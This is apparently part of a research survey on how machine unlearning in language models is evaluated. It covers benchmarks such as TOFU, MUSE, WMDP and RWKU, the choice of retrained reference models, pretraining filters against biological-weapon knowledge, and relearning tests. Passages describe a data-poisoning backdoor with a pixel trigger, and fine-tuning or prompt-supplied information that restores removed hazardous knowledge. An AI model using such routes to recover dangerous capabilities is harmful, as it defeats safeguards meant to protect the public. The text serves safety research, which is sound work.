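On the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.98 would score (0.98 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +109%, and one with an AUC of 0.02 would score about −96%. Scores within 5% of zero are acceptable, which here means an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, failed in both directions. It scored +108.1% when Lee and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on retained text. When they instead penalised departures from the original model's predictions on retained text, it scored −96.1%, hardly better than the original model's −99.8%. Dividing by the reference's AUC allows for cases where the forgotten and held-out texts differ for reasons unrelated to training.

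The first two criteria use the reference less well. Both measure how much of the true text or answer the model reproduces, on a scale from 0 to 100, and treat lower scores as better. On questions about the forgotten news, the original model scored 63.9 and the reference 33.1. Plain gradient ascent scored 0, which passes the criterion. But 0 is 33.1 points from the reference, and the original model was 30.8 points away, so by this measure unlearning moved the model further from the reference. The model's score on questions about the retained articles also fell from 55.2 to 0.

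Lee and colleagues also used the reference to decide when to stop each gradient-based run. They stopped as soon as the model's score on retained material fell below the reference's, or after ten passes if it never did. A company handling a real deletion request would not have the reference's score.

### Going back to an earlier model

Some unlearning methods make a model forget a falsehood without bringing back the truth. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) built a test for this from 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They changed some of the facts, for example by moving Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the false versions. They trained a pretrained model further on those passages until it gave wrong answers, then tried to make it unlearn the passages.

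The reference is the model as it was before it was trained on the false passages, which the experimenters already have, so no separate training run is needed. If an unlearning method works, the model should again give South Africa as Mandela's birthplace, although none of the data used for unlearning says so. Gradient ascent and a method that adds a KL-divergence term to keep the model's other predictions stable both removed the false facts but mostly failed to restore the true ones. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forgotten text but limits how far the model can drift, restored them in most cases. It did worse on facts that the model had originally predicted with low confidence. These methods had scored similarly on earlier benchmarks that tested only forgetting and general usefulness.

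This test is stricter than requiring a low score on questions about the removed material, since a model that has merely stopped answering fails it. But the setting is easy in one respect, because the model was trained on everything it is supposed to keep before it was trained on the material to be removed.

### Benchmarks with no retrained model

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has neither a retrained model nor a fine-tuning reference. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 to test whether unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge. According to *TULIP*, it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Each has four options, so researchers aim for the 25% accuracy that guessing would give. They use scientific papers from PubMed and code-related text from GitHub as the material to unlearn, and MMLU, a general-knowledge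 test, to check whether the model has lost anything else.

In the published results that Thaker and colleagues list, Zephyr-7B, the model in the WMDP paper, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly. After RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed, it answered 31.2% correctly, and its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. These results can't confirm that RMU succeeded, because nobody knows what a model that had never read the PubMed papers would have scored. If ordinary biology textbooks are enough to answer some of the questions, that model would score above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU may have removed too much, since it also cut accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, and the model was supposed to keep its knowledge of virology.

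RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning, also from 2024) tests whether a model can be made to forget 200 celebrities it learned about in pretraining. Its 13,131 questions include fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Jin and colleagues, who built it, deliberately supply no list of training documents to remove, so there is no retain set to retrain on. Yoon and colleagues point out that the scores measure how a model's answers change, not how close it comes to a retrained model. RWKU also tests whether the model keeps its knowledge of "neighbours", facts closely related to a celebrity. But a model that had never read about a film star might well know less about the star's films. Without a retrained model to compare against, we cannot tell how much of the loss on neighbouring facts is an error. Thaker and colleagues report that no baseline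 method did well on both sets of questions.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What researchers compare it with | What "retrained" means there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | One model without those authors | Fine-tuned on the other authors, from the same pretrained weights |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | One model without those texts | Fine-tuned on the retain set, from the same pretrained weights |
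| RESTOR | False facts about 50 real people | The model before it read the false facts | No retraining; an earlier state of the same model |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security | Guessing (25%), and the original model's general knowledge | No such model |
| RWKU | 200 real celebrities | The original model's answers | No such model |

### High scores without forgetting

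TOFU provides a retain model as a reference, but some researchers don't use it. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods judged against retraining, name two 2025 papers that ran TOFU without the retain model and judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the answers. One is by Yuan and colleagues, whose forget efficacy score combines several measures of the model's answers into one number, and a higher number always counts as better. *KUDA* (2026) also uses this score on TOFU.

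TOFU's figures show that an unlearning method has gone too far if it brings ROUGE (overlap with the true answer's wording) down to zero. Before Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on facts about TOFU's invented authors, its answers to questions about them scored 0.364, against 0.985 afterwards. The pretrained model knew nothing about these authors, so it presumably scored 0.364 because the true answers repeat much of the question and many of their words are easy to guess. Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 before fine-tuning.

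Thaker and colleagues built an extreme case, a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the name of a forgotten author appears in the question or in the model's answer, the filter replaces the answer with an apology. On the 1% and 5% splits it refused every question it should have, and on the 10% split it missed one in 400, where the text gave only the author's surname. It never interfered with the retained questions. But the filter would not pass the forget quality test that Maini and colleagues designed, because any answer containing the name has probability zero, which makes the truth ratio undefined. So this result counts against scoring TOFU by refusals, but hardly against forget quality.

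They also asked TOFU questions in pairs, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model that had never seen the forgotten author invented an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly. An unlearned model trained to say "I don't know" refused both questions. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions it should block, blocked neither and answered both correctly. Both unlearning methods had looked good when the questions were asked one at a time.

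The change was smaller for WMDP. In the MMLU questions that test retained knowledge, Thaker and colleagues kept the correct option but replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text to be unlearned. The model without unlearning generally did slightly better, since one wrong answer had become easier to rule out. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28%, which left the model close to guessing. RMU seems to have made the model break down whenever certain terms appear, and there is no reason to expect this from a model that had never read the PubMed papers.

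ECO's classifier had a different flaw on WMDP, in that it had learned to rely on the word "college". The testing software adds a line to each question naming its subject, and many of the retained subjects have "college" in their names, but the dangerous ones don't. Without that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

These tests are all mild because none of them used adversarial prompts or changed the models' weights. A relearning test would be much harder to pass.

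### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

A method that matches TOFU's retain model on a reliable test has removed the effect of text that the model saw briefly at the end of training. People who ask for deletion are more likely to appear in the pretraining data, and the result applies to them only if knowledge from pretraining is about as hard to remove as knowledge from that late training.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that take images as well as text. They compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, had learned the real subjects in pretraining and the invented ones through fine-tuning. The researchers then ran NPO on each set with identical settings. In both models, accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass over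 the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly.

They also give a theoretical argument. Knowledge that came from fine-tuning can always be removed at no cost to older knowledge, by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge there is no such earlier state, and under their assumptions the loss on other subjects is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

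where $\gamma$ is how far the score on the forgotten subject has to fall, and $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The bound is positive only when $\gamma$ is greater than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so it concerns removals above a certain size. Beyond that size, the minimum loss grows roughly with the square of the amount forgotten.

The first half of the argument fits TOFU less well than it seems to, because returning to the pretrained weights would remove the forgotten authors and also the 180 or more others that the model is supposed to keep. The slower forgetting in the experiment could come from the variety of sources and not from pretraining itself, since a real landmark appears in many documents and photographs and a fictitious one appears in only a handful of training examples. Under either explanation, success on TOFU probably does not predict success on real data. The evidence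 comes from image-and-text models, and the size of the gap could differ in text-only models.

A fine-tuning reference cannot show whether an unlearned model retains knowledge of the target text from pretraining, because both models had the same pretraining. In the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the reference was trained on a fan wiki but not the books, and it still scored 28.9 on questions about the books, against 59.4 for the original model. That result is correct by the standard of data deletion, since the request was to remove only the books. But if the pretraining data had included the books, the reference would have contained knowledge of them too, and an unlearned model that kept all of that knowledge would have matched it. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues chose pretrained models that had not been trained on the texts.

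### The case for fine-tuning references

Maini and colleagues describe the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge as a limitation "by design". Pretraining corpora are so large that it is hard to count how often, and in how many forms, a person appears in them. With invented authors, the experimenter knows every sentence the model has read about them. The setting is meant to resemble a private person with a single Wikipedia article, whom they consider a more likely candidate for deletion than a pop star. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that the experimenter can train a model without the forget set and compare the unlearned model against it. The model trained without the forget set also shows how useful a successfully unlearned model could be, so a researcher can tell whether a loss of ability was avoidable.

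By the arithmetic above, a laboratory could fine-tune tens of thousands of references for the cost of one pretraining run, which would be enough for the repeated measurements that the NeurIPS challenge used. TOFU and MUSE still use only one reference for each forget set. Maini and colleagues considered the challenge's procedure and judged it infeasible for language models. That is true if each reference must be pretrained, but if each one takes five passes of fine-tuning over 4,000 short answers, it depends on the budget. MUSE reports 95% intervals, but they come from resampling the questions and don't measure how much a second fine-tuning run would differ.

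Thaker and colleagues recommend studying the removal of fine-tuning data, because retraining is feasible there and gives an accurate baseline. Chew and colleagues instead recommend studying the removal of real pretrained knowledge, because that is what people will want removed. Their benchmark, GEMMU, tests the removal of such knowledge, so it has no reference model. It ranks methods by their accuracy on retained subjects minus their accuracy on forgotten ones, which makes zero the best possible accuracy on a forgotten subject. The top-ranked method for LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.00 on all three kinds of text-only question about the forgotten subjects. A model that had never encountered those people and places would probably have guessed a few answers correctly, but finding out how many would require pretraining one.

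## Which data should the retrained model leave out?

Developers retraining a model could leave out only the documents in the forget set, or every document on the subject, including those not in the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for both goals, although each requires a different retrained model.

### Untraining and unlearning

They call the first goal untraining. It is the classical definition under a new name, with $\approx$ in place of the bounds in $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$:

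$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

They keep "unlearning" for the second goal, where the forget set $S$ contains only some examples of a concept or behaviour. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is the complete set of examples of it in the training data, the method should satisfy

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

The method still receives only $S$, so it has to generalise from the listed examples to the unlisted ones. Unlearning in this sense means removing a topic, whereas untraining means deleting data.

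Suppose 100 training documents mention the year in which a factory closed, and a newspaper asks for the deletion of its 20 articles among them. The original model gives the correct year a probability of 0.90. A model retrained without the 20 articles gives it 0.88, because the other 80 documents teach the same fact. A model retrained without all 100 gives it 0.02. Now an unlearning method erases the fact and brings the probability down to 0.02. It fails the newspaper's test by 0.86 and passes the test for topic removal exactly. The untouched original model is only 0.02 away from the newspaper's target on this question. (It could still fail on others, for instance if it can recite the articles word for word and the retrained model can't.)

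If the forget set lists all 100 documents, then $S = S^{\text{full}}$ and the two goals are the same. Triantafillou and colleagues mention one other case where this happens, in which removing $S$ also removes everything the model could have learned from the remaining examples, but they don't expect it to occur in practice.

How much untraining should change a model depends on how strongly each listed example affects the model's output for that example (its memorisation score) and for other examples (its cross-influence). If both are low, the model should barely change. If only memorisation is high, the model should get worse on just the listed examples. If both are high, it should also get worse on unlisted examples. Topic removal, by contrast, should always bring the model down to the level of one that never encountered the topic.

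The goal also determines which tests make sense. A membership inference attack might detect none of the newspaper's 20 articles in the unlearned model but still detect the other 80 documents. That result is good for data deletion but bad for topic removal. For the same reason, Triantafillou and colleagues consider these attacks on the forget set the wrong test when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour.

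### What should the word cover?

Yoon and colleagues use the words the other way round, keeping "unlearning" for data deletion and giving every other aim a different name. The two groups also disagree on whether a retrained model can be defined as the target for topic removal. Triantafillou and colleagues define one, $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. Yoon and colleagues argue that what belongs to the topic has to be decided as a matter of policy. The training data doesn't determine whether forgetting how to make bombs includes forgetting ordinary chemistry, or whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

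They sort the other aims into five classes:

| Aim | What researchers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The probability of particular outputs | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Obfuscation | The model's internal activations or its certainty, so that answers on the subject become unreliable | RMU |
| Editing | What the model asserts about a person or fact | Fine-tuning on substitute answers |
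| Refusal | The model's willingness to answer | Training it to reply "I don't know" |
| Intervention at inference time | The software or prompt around the model, but not its weights | A filter on names |

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that these classes overlap. A method's class also doesn't determine its goal. Gradient ascent is classed as suppression, but researchers who judge it against TOFU's retain model are testing it as data deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues raise a similar question about NPO. Researchers found that after NPO, models no longer gave the forgotten answers but still gave paraphrases of them. This is a failure if the goal is topic removal, but it may not be if the goal is data deletion and the remaining data support the paraphrases.

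People who define unlearning by capability have a reply to Yoon and colleagues, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition behind it. The forget set is a curated collection of examples that demonstrate the unwanted capability, and the examples need not come from the training data. Unlearning succeeds if the capability stays low even after a relearning test, so silence on the subject is not enough. The ideal is an "oracle", a model trained on the original model's pretraining data after perfect filtering of all content "directly related" to the capability. This definition therefore also has a retrained model as its reference.

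This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to decide what "directly related" covers. In one of their experiments, the unwanted capability is Korean and everything else in the training data is English, so the boundary is obvious. A boundary around dangerous chemistry would be harder to draw. Triantafillou and colleagues also limit their own definition to concepts with a well-defined $S^{\text{full}}$. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from almost any picture.

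Yoon and colleagues consider several other objections, including that users only need the model not to answer. They agree that this can be enough when exposure is the only risk, but not when the data's influence must be gone or the forgetting has to survive further training. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model. They reply that matching a retrained model is still a different standard from non-disclosure, even if retraining is unaffordable, and that researchers can name and justify a substitute for the retrained model.

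A third objection is that a retrained model may be a poor product, because it may invent answers about the missing material or answer correctly from duplicates elsewhere in the data. Both outcomes are acceptable under the retraining standard, since a model trained without the deleted data would have behaved that way. An owner who wants the model to refuse instead would need a refusal policy in addition to deletion.

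Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as the umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues criticise the existing pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because both kinds of method take a list of examples as input, and it is unclear whether the labels refer to that input or to the outcome. They also argue that shared terms make results easier to compare than if each paper simply stated its own problem. The terms matter less than the reference, though, because readers have what they need under either scheme if a paper specifies which data its reference model left out.

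### Capabilities that came from the deleted data

In the factory example, data deletion requires less forgetting than topic removal, but in other cases it can require a model to lose a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics, and the other company later demands that the developer remove the influence of its data.

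Suppose the original model solves 60% of a set of new mathematics problems, and a model retrained without the borrowed reasoning solves 45%. The developer applies a method that makes the original model fail on every question in the borrowed data, but it still solves 60% of the new problems. It appears to have forgotten the data while keeping the full benefit. To match the retrained model, it would have to drop to 45%. Yoon and colleagues call a skill gained from the borrowed data a derived capability. They accept that a successful deletion may make the model worse at tasks its owner cares about. A method designed to preserve the skill may be useful, but by their definition it isn't machine unlearning.

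Unlearning methods are usually scored by how much general ability the model keeps. This score is harder to interpret if part of that ability came from the forget set, because a method that keeps all of the ability has then failed to delete the data. Measuring how much came from the forget set requires a retrained model.

### When the list is incomplete

An experiment with poisoned data has measured one derived capability and the gap between the two retrained models. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears. Developers who discover the attack rarely find every poisoned example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They added a small white patch, about 3 of the 1,024 pixels, to 500 of the 50,000 training images and labelled all 500 as the same class. A model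 trained on this data puts patched images in that class, whatever they show.

They then retrained from scratch after removing between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. Accuracy on patched test images did not improve when they removed less than 80%, and even removing 80% did not eliminate the poison's effect. Only 100 poisoned images remained at 80%, about 0.2% of the training data. So $A(D \setminus S)$ still had nearly all of the poison's effect when $S$ contained four fifths of $S^{\text{full}}$.

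The gap was smaller in a second experiment, with the labels swapped on half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining improved accuracy steadily as more of the wrong labels were identified. The difference seems to depend on how few examples can teach the unwanted behaviour. The patch is a very consistent signal, and attackers choose such triggers because a few examples are enough. Both experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how many documents a language model needs to learn an ordinary fact.

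Selective Synaptic Dampening, an approximate method that shrinks the weights that matter unusually much for the listed examples, handled the poisoned images better than retraining did. It removed the patch's effect when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, although it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. It did not help with the cats and dogs. A researcher who scored the method by its closeness to the model retrained without the listed 10% would have counted its success on the poison as an error, because the retrained model still responded to the trigger.

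Removing a well-chosen part of $S^{\text{full}}$ might be enough. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) look for the smallest set of examples whose removal leaves the remaining data far from the unwanted distribution but close to the wanted one, as measured by KL divergence. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) starts from the observation that a small, influential subset often carries much of a topic's effect, while removing a small random subset often achieves little. If that holds for language model pretraining, a developer could come close to $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$ without finding every document in $S^{\text{full}}$. Measuring how close would still require a model trained with all of $S^{\text{full}}$ removed.

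### Near-duplicates

Deletion requests raise the same difficulty when the training data contain near-copies of the listed material. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built datasets to test this. For images, they made near-copies of chosen training pictures by altering them slightly. They then retrained from scratch without a chosen picture and used a reconstruction attack, which tries to recover training images from a model's weights.

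The recovered image still resembled the deleted one when similar pictures remained in the training data, but not when there were none. Removing the five similar pictures along with the deleted one solved the problem. On a dataset of clothing images, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with removing the single picture.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on questions and answers from a safety dataset, with 50 paraphrases of each target, then tried to unlearn one target at a time with eight existing methods. After unlearning, the models usually still answered the paraphrased questions better than before fine-tuning, and they retained almost all the targets better than models trained without paraphrases. Scores on the similar questions fell to roughly their level before fine-tuning when the unlearning included newly written paraphrases and added noise to the model's internal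 representation of the text.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most methods, including retraining from scratch, do not meet the original definition of unlearning. Their evidence on retraining comes only from image models, because they considered retraining language models too costly. The conclusion also depends on a broad meaning of "influence", in which a deleted example's influence includes what the model learns from similar examples. Under the classical definition, the model retrained without the deleted picture cannot fail, because it is the standard. Their results still show that a model can meet the standard for data deletion and may retain the information. When they also removed the five similar pictures, they switched from $S$ to $S^{\text{full}}$.

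The reason for a deletion request determines which of the two it requires. Xu and colleagues argue that privacy law demands complete removal of the data's influence. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) are more cautious. They suggest that if someone complains that a company used their data without consent, it may be acceptable for the model to infer the same facts from other data the company processed with proper consent.

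### Removing data does not prevent outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removing training data nor suppressing outputs guarantees the other. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on Creative Commons images. They treat it as a model retrained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, because its training data contain none. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World.

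Before retraining, someone has to choose how much related data to leave out. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, one could remove only the copyrighted images, but this would leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would lose far more than intended. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks partly for this reason. The choice affects whether an unlearning method looks good or bad when compared with the retrained model.

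Even with a sensible boundary, the retrained model may still produce the unwanted output. It could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which few people would want to remove, or a user could paste the missing information into the prompt. $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$ is therefore a reference for what a model learned about a topic in training, and some unwanted answers from it aren't evidence that the retraining went wrong.

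### Which target does a topic filter approximate?

A topic filter removes documents by subject, whether or not anyone has asked for their deletion. A model pretrained on the filtered corpus therefore approximates $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, the target for topic removal. The approximation is imperfect because real filters miss some relevant documents and discard some irrelevant ones.

The filtered model would be a poor reference for the newspaper. If the filter removed all 100 documents about the factory, the filtered model would give the closing year a probability of about 0.02. Compared with that, an unlearned model that correctly gave the year a probability of 0.88 would appear to have forgotten almost nothing.

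Let $F$ be the set of documents that the filter removed, including any it removed by mistake. If the developer trained the filtered model by the same procedure as the original, it is a retrained model for exactly the request "delete $F$", and it meets the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend. Nobody is likely to make that request, because people want the topic removed. How well the filtered model serves as a reference for topic removal depends on how much the difference between $F$ and $S^{\text{full}}$ changes what the model learns.

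## How is a model trained on filtered data made, and what can it do?

The most thoroughly documented filtered language models come from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that never learned a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it after the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this.

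The researchers pretrained one model on a full corpus (the original model) and several more on filtered versions of it (the filtered models). All have the same architecture, with 6.9 billion weights, and started from random weights. The filtering removed the biology that the WMDP benchmark tests, which stands in for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Building the filter

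O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 papers that WMDP's makers had marked as material to forget. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, list the specialised terms in 15,231 of these papers. The same model then kept only the terms that pointed to biological risk even without context. The researchers also dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

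A program searches every document for these terms and sends any document with fewer than two straight into the training corpus. This search takes little compute, and it passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of those for the last stage of training.

The remaining documents can go on to ModernBERT-Large, a much smaller model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Scientific papers alone would have been too narrow a training set, so they added versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains the unwanted material. The filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about 1%.

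The strong filter removes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents for the last stage. The weak filter handles the pretraining documents the same way, but in the last stage it sends flagged documents to the classifier, which removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

### Training and its cost

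Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of English web text. For the last stage, called annealing, O'Brien and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each weight update) again and trained on another 50 billion tokens. Half of these were new web text, and most of the rest were scientific papers, instructions and encyclopedia articles. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP. They trained only until that model reached 50% on the public biology questions, which is lower than the scores of other open models of similar size.

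One training run took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This is more than the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, mainly because the training software repeats some calculations to save memory. The version of the filter that used the most computation, with the keyword search and the classifier in both stages, took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations to build and run, or 0.83% of the training run. About half of those operations were used to generate extra training documents for the classifier. The weak filter took 0.61% of the training run.

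Filtering took more GPU time than these percentages suggest. A full filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours used by a training run. The keyword search runs on CPUs, and a small classifier probably uses a GPU much less efficiently than pretraining does, which may explain the gap.

### What the filtered models know

A model can score well above chance on the biology part of WMDP without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers therefore used two harder versions of the test. One keeps the remaining 868 questions in multiple-choice form. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which leaves the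 options out of the prompt. The testing software calculates the probability the model gives each of the four answers, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
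| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Filtering lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 12 points above guessing. Part of this gap probably exists because the model can rule out wrong options. The strongly filtered model scored 49.14% on the 405 questions that are easy to game, and some such questions may remain among the other 868. The rest of the gap could come from real knowledge in documents that the filter kept.

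A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-like text, so the model saw fewer examples of the test format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the keyword list caught. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

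These results help estimate how well a model would do on WMDP if it had never read the material, which the published WMDP results left open. On all 1,273 biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79%, the strongly filtered model 39.91% and the weakly filtered one 41.16%. If these models are a fair guide, researchers who aim for 25% on the full benchmark are aiming about 15 points too low. Zephyr-7B started higher, at 63.7%, and RMU lowered its score to 31.2%. That was probably too far as well, although only a filtered version of Zephyr could show whether it was.

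The filter was also well matched to this exam, because its keyword list came partly from papers that were also used to write the WMDP questions. A filter built from other material on the same subject might lower the scores less, and this filter might lower scores less on questions from other sources.

The general tests are MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The strong filter reduced the average by half a point and MMLU by 1.7 points. The model trained with the weak filter averaged nearly two points higher than the unfiltered model, almost entirely because it scored 54.05% on LAMBADA, compared with 47.08%. Removing biology should not make a model much better at predicting the last word of a passage. Another of the paper's tables lists the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.87%, so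 the measurement itself seems to vary by several points.

### Relearning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which adds a small set of trainable weights at several layers of a model after pretraining. Training these weights changes the model's internal activations on text about the unwanted subject so that they no longer resemble the originals, and leaves activations on other text nearly the same. The researchers also tested a variant that disturbs the activations during training to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. On plain questions, models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models on multiple choice and slightly higher on the cloze test.

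In the relearning tests, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with only post-training safeguards. The tests ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens on the removed subject, around 0.06% of the tokens used in training. The longest test in the comparable earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list had 3,000 steps. When the researchers disturbed the models' activations instead of fine-tuning them, filtering still did better on the cloze test, but circuit breaking with the extra adversarial training did better on multiple-choice questions. Using both methods gave the most consistent protection.

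They concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Each of their tests took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that making WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. They call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

They fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This fits the view that circuit breaking leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts its use, so almost any further training can undo it. A retrained model has no hidden knowledge that unrelated text could bring back. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a useful check on an unlearned model.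 If the model's scores on the forgotten subject rise afterwards, it differs from a retrained model in a way that testing before fine-tuning did not show.

### How much resistance does filtering give?

Smaller models trained on filtered data have relearned much faster. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of 113 million to just over 1 billion weights after removing the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. They counted how many tokens of medical research text each filtered model had to train on before its loss on such text fell to the unfiltered model's level. The smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens and the largest needed 0.10 million, about a three-thousandth of the token budget in *Deep Ignorance*.

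The two results use different measures, loss and exam questions. A model's average loss on medical prose can fall quickly as the model picks up the style and vocabulary of research papers, well before it can answer exam questions about their content. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the best fine-tuning settings for each model separately, and even their largest model has less than a sixth as many weights. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributes. A researcher who uses a filtered model as the reference in a relearning test has to choose between loss and exam questions, and that choice may determine whether the filtered model looks resistant.

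Glarou and Jaggi also trained models that took occasional steps during pretraining to raise the loss on some of the removed medical documents. At the largest size, these models needed 2.09 million tokens of relearning to reach the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The added steps may be a better safeguard, but they make the model a worse reference for unlearning because it has been trained on documents that a reference model should never have read. Before any relearning, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 4.09 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 for the model trained on filtered data alone. A model that had never read the documents would be closer to 1.27.

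*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the relearning gap between filtered and unfiltered models can vanish or reverse depending on how the same weights are represented. These tests were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so they don't overturn the longer results, but they suggest that the speed of relearning depends on more than which documents a model was trained on.

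Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-weight model that other researchers had pretrained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to manipulate with example prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. If they are right, a filtered model can be a useful reference for unlearning knowledge of virology but a poor one for unlearning rudeness.

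### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never read about a subject can still use information about it in its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that this is a problem even for exact unlearning. In their example, a developer removes all knowledge of tigers from a model, but the model still knows about cats, stripes and size. A user can explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing knowledge of stripes as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. The paper has no experiments, and it deals only with controlling what a model outputs, not with privacy.

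O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. No defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

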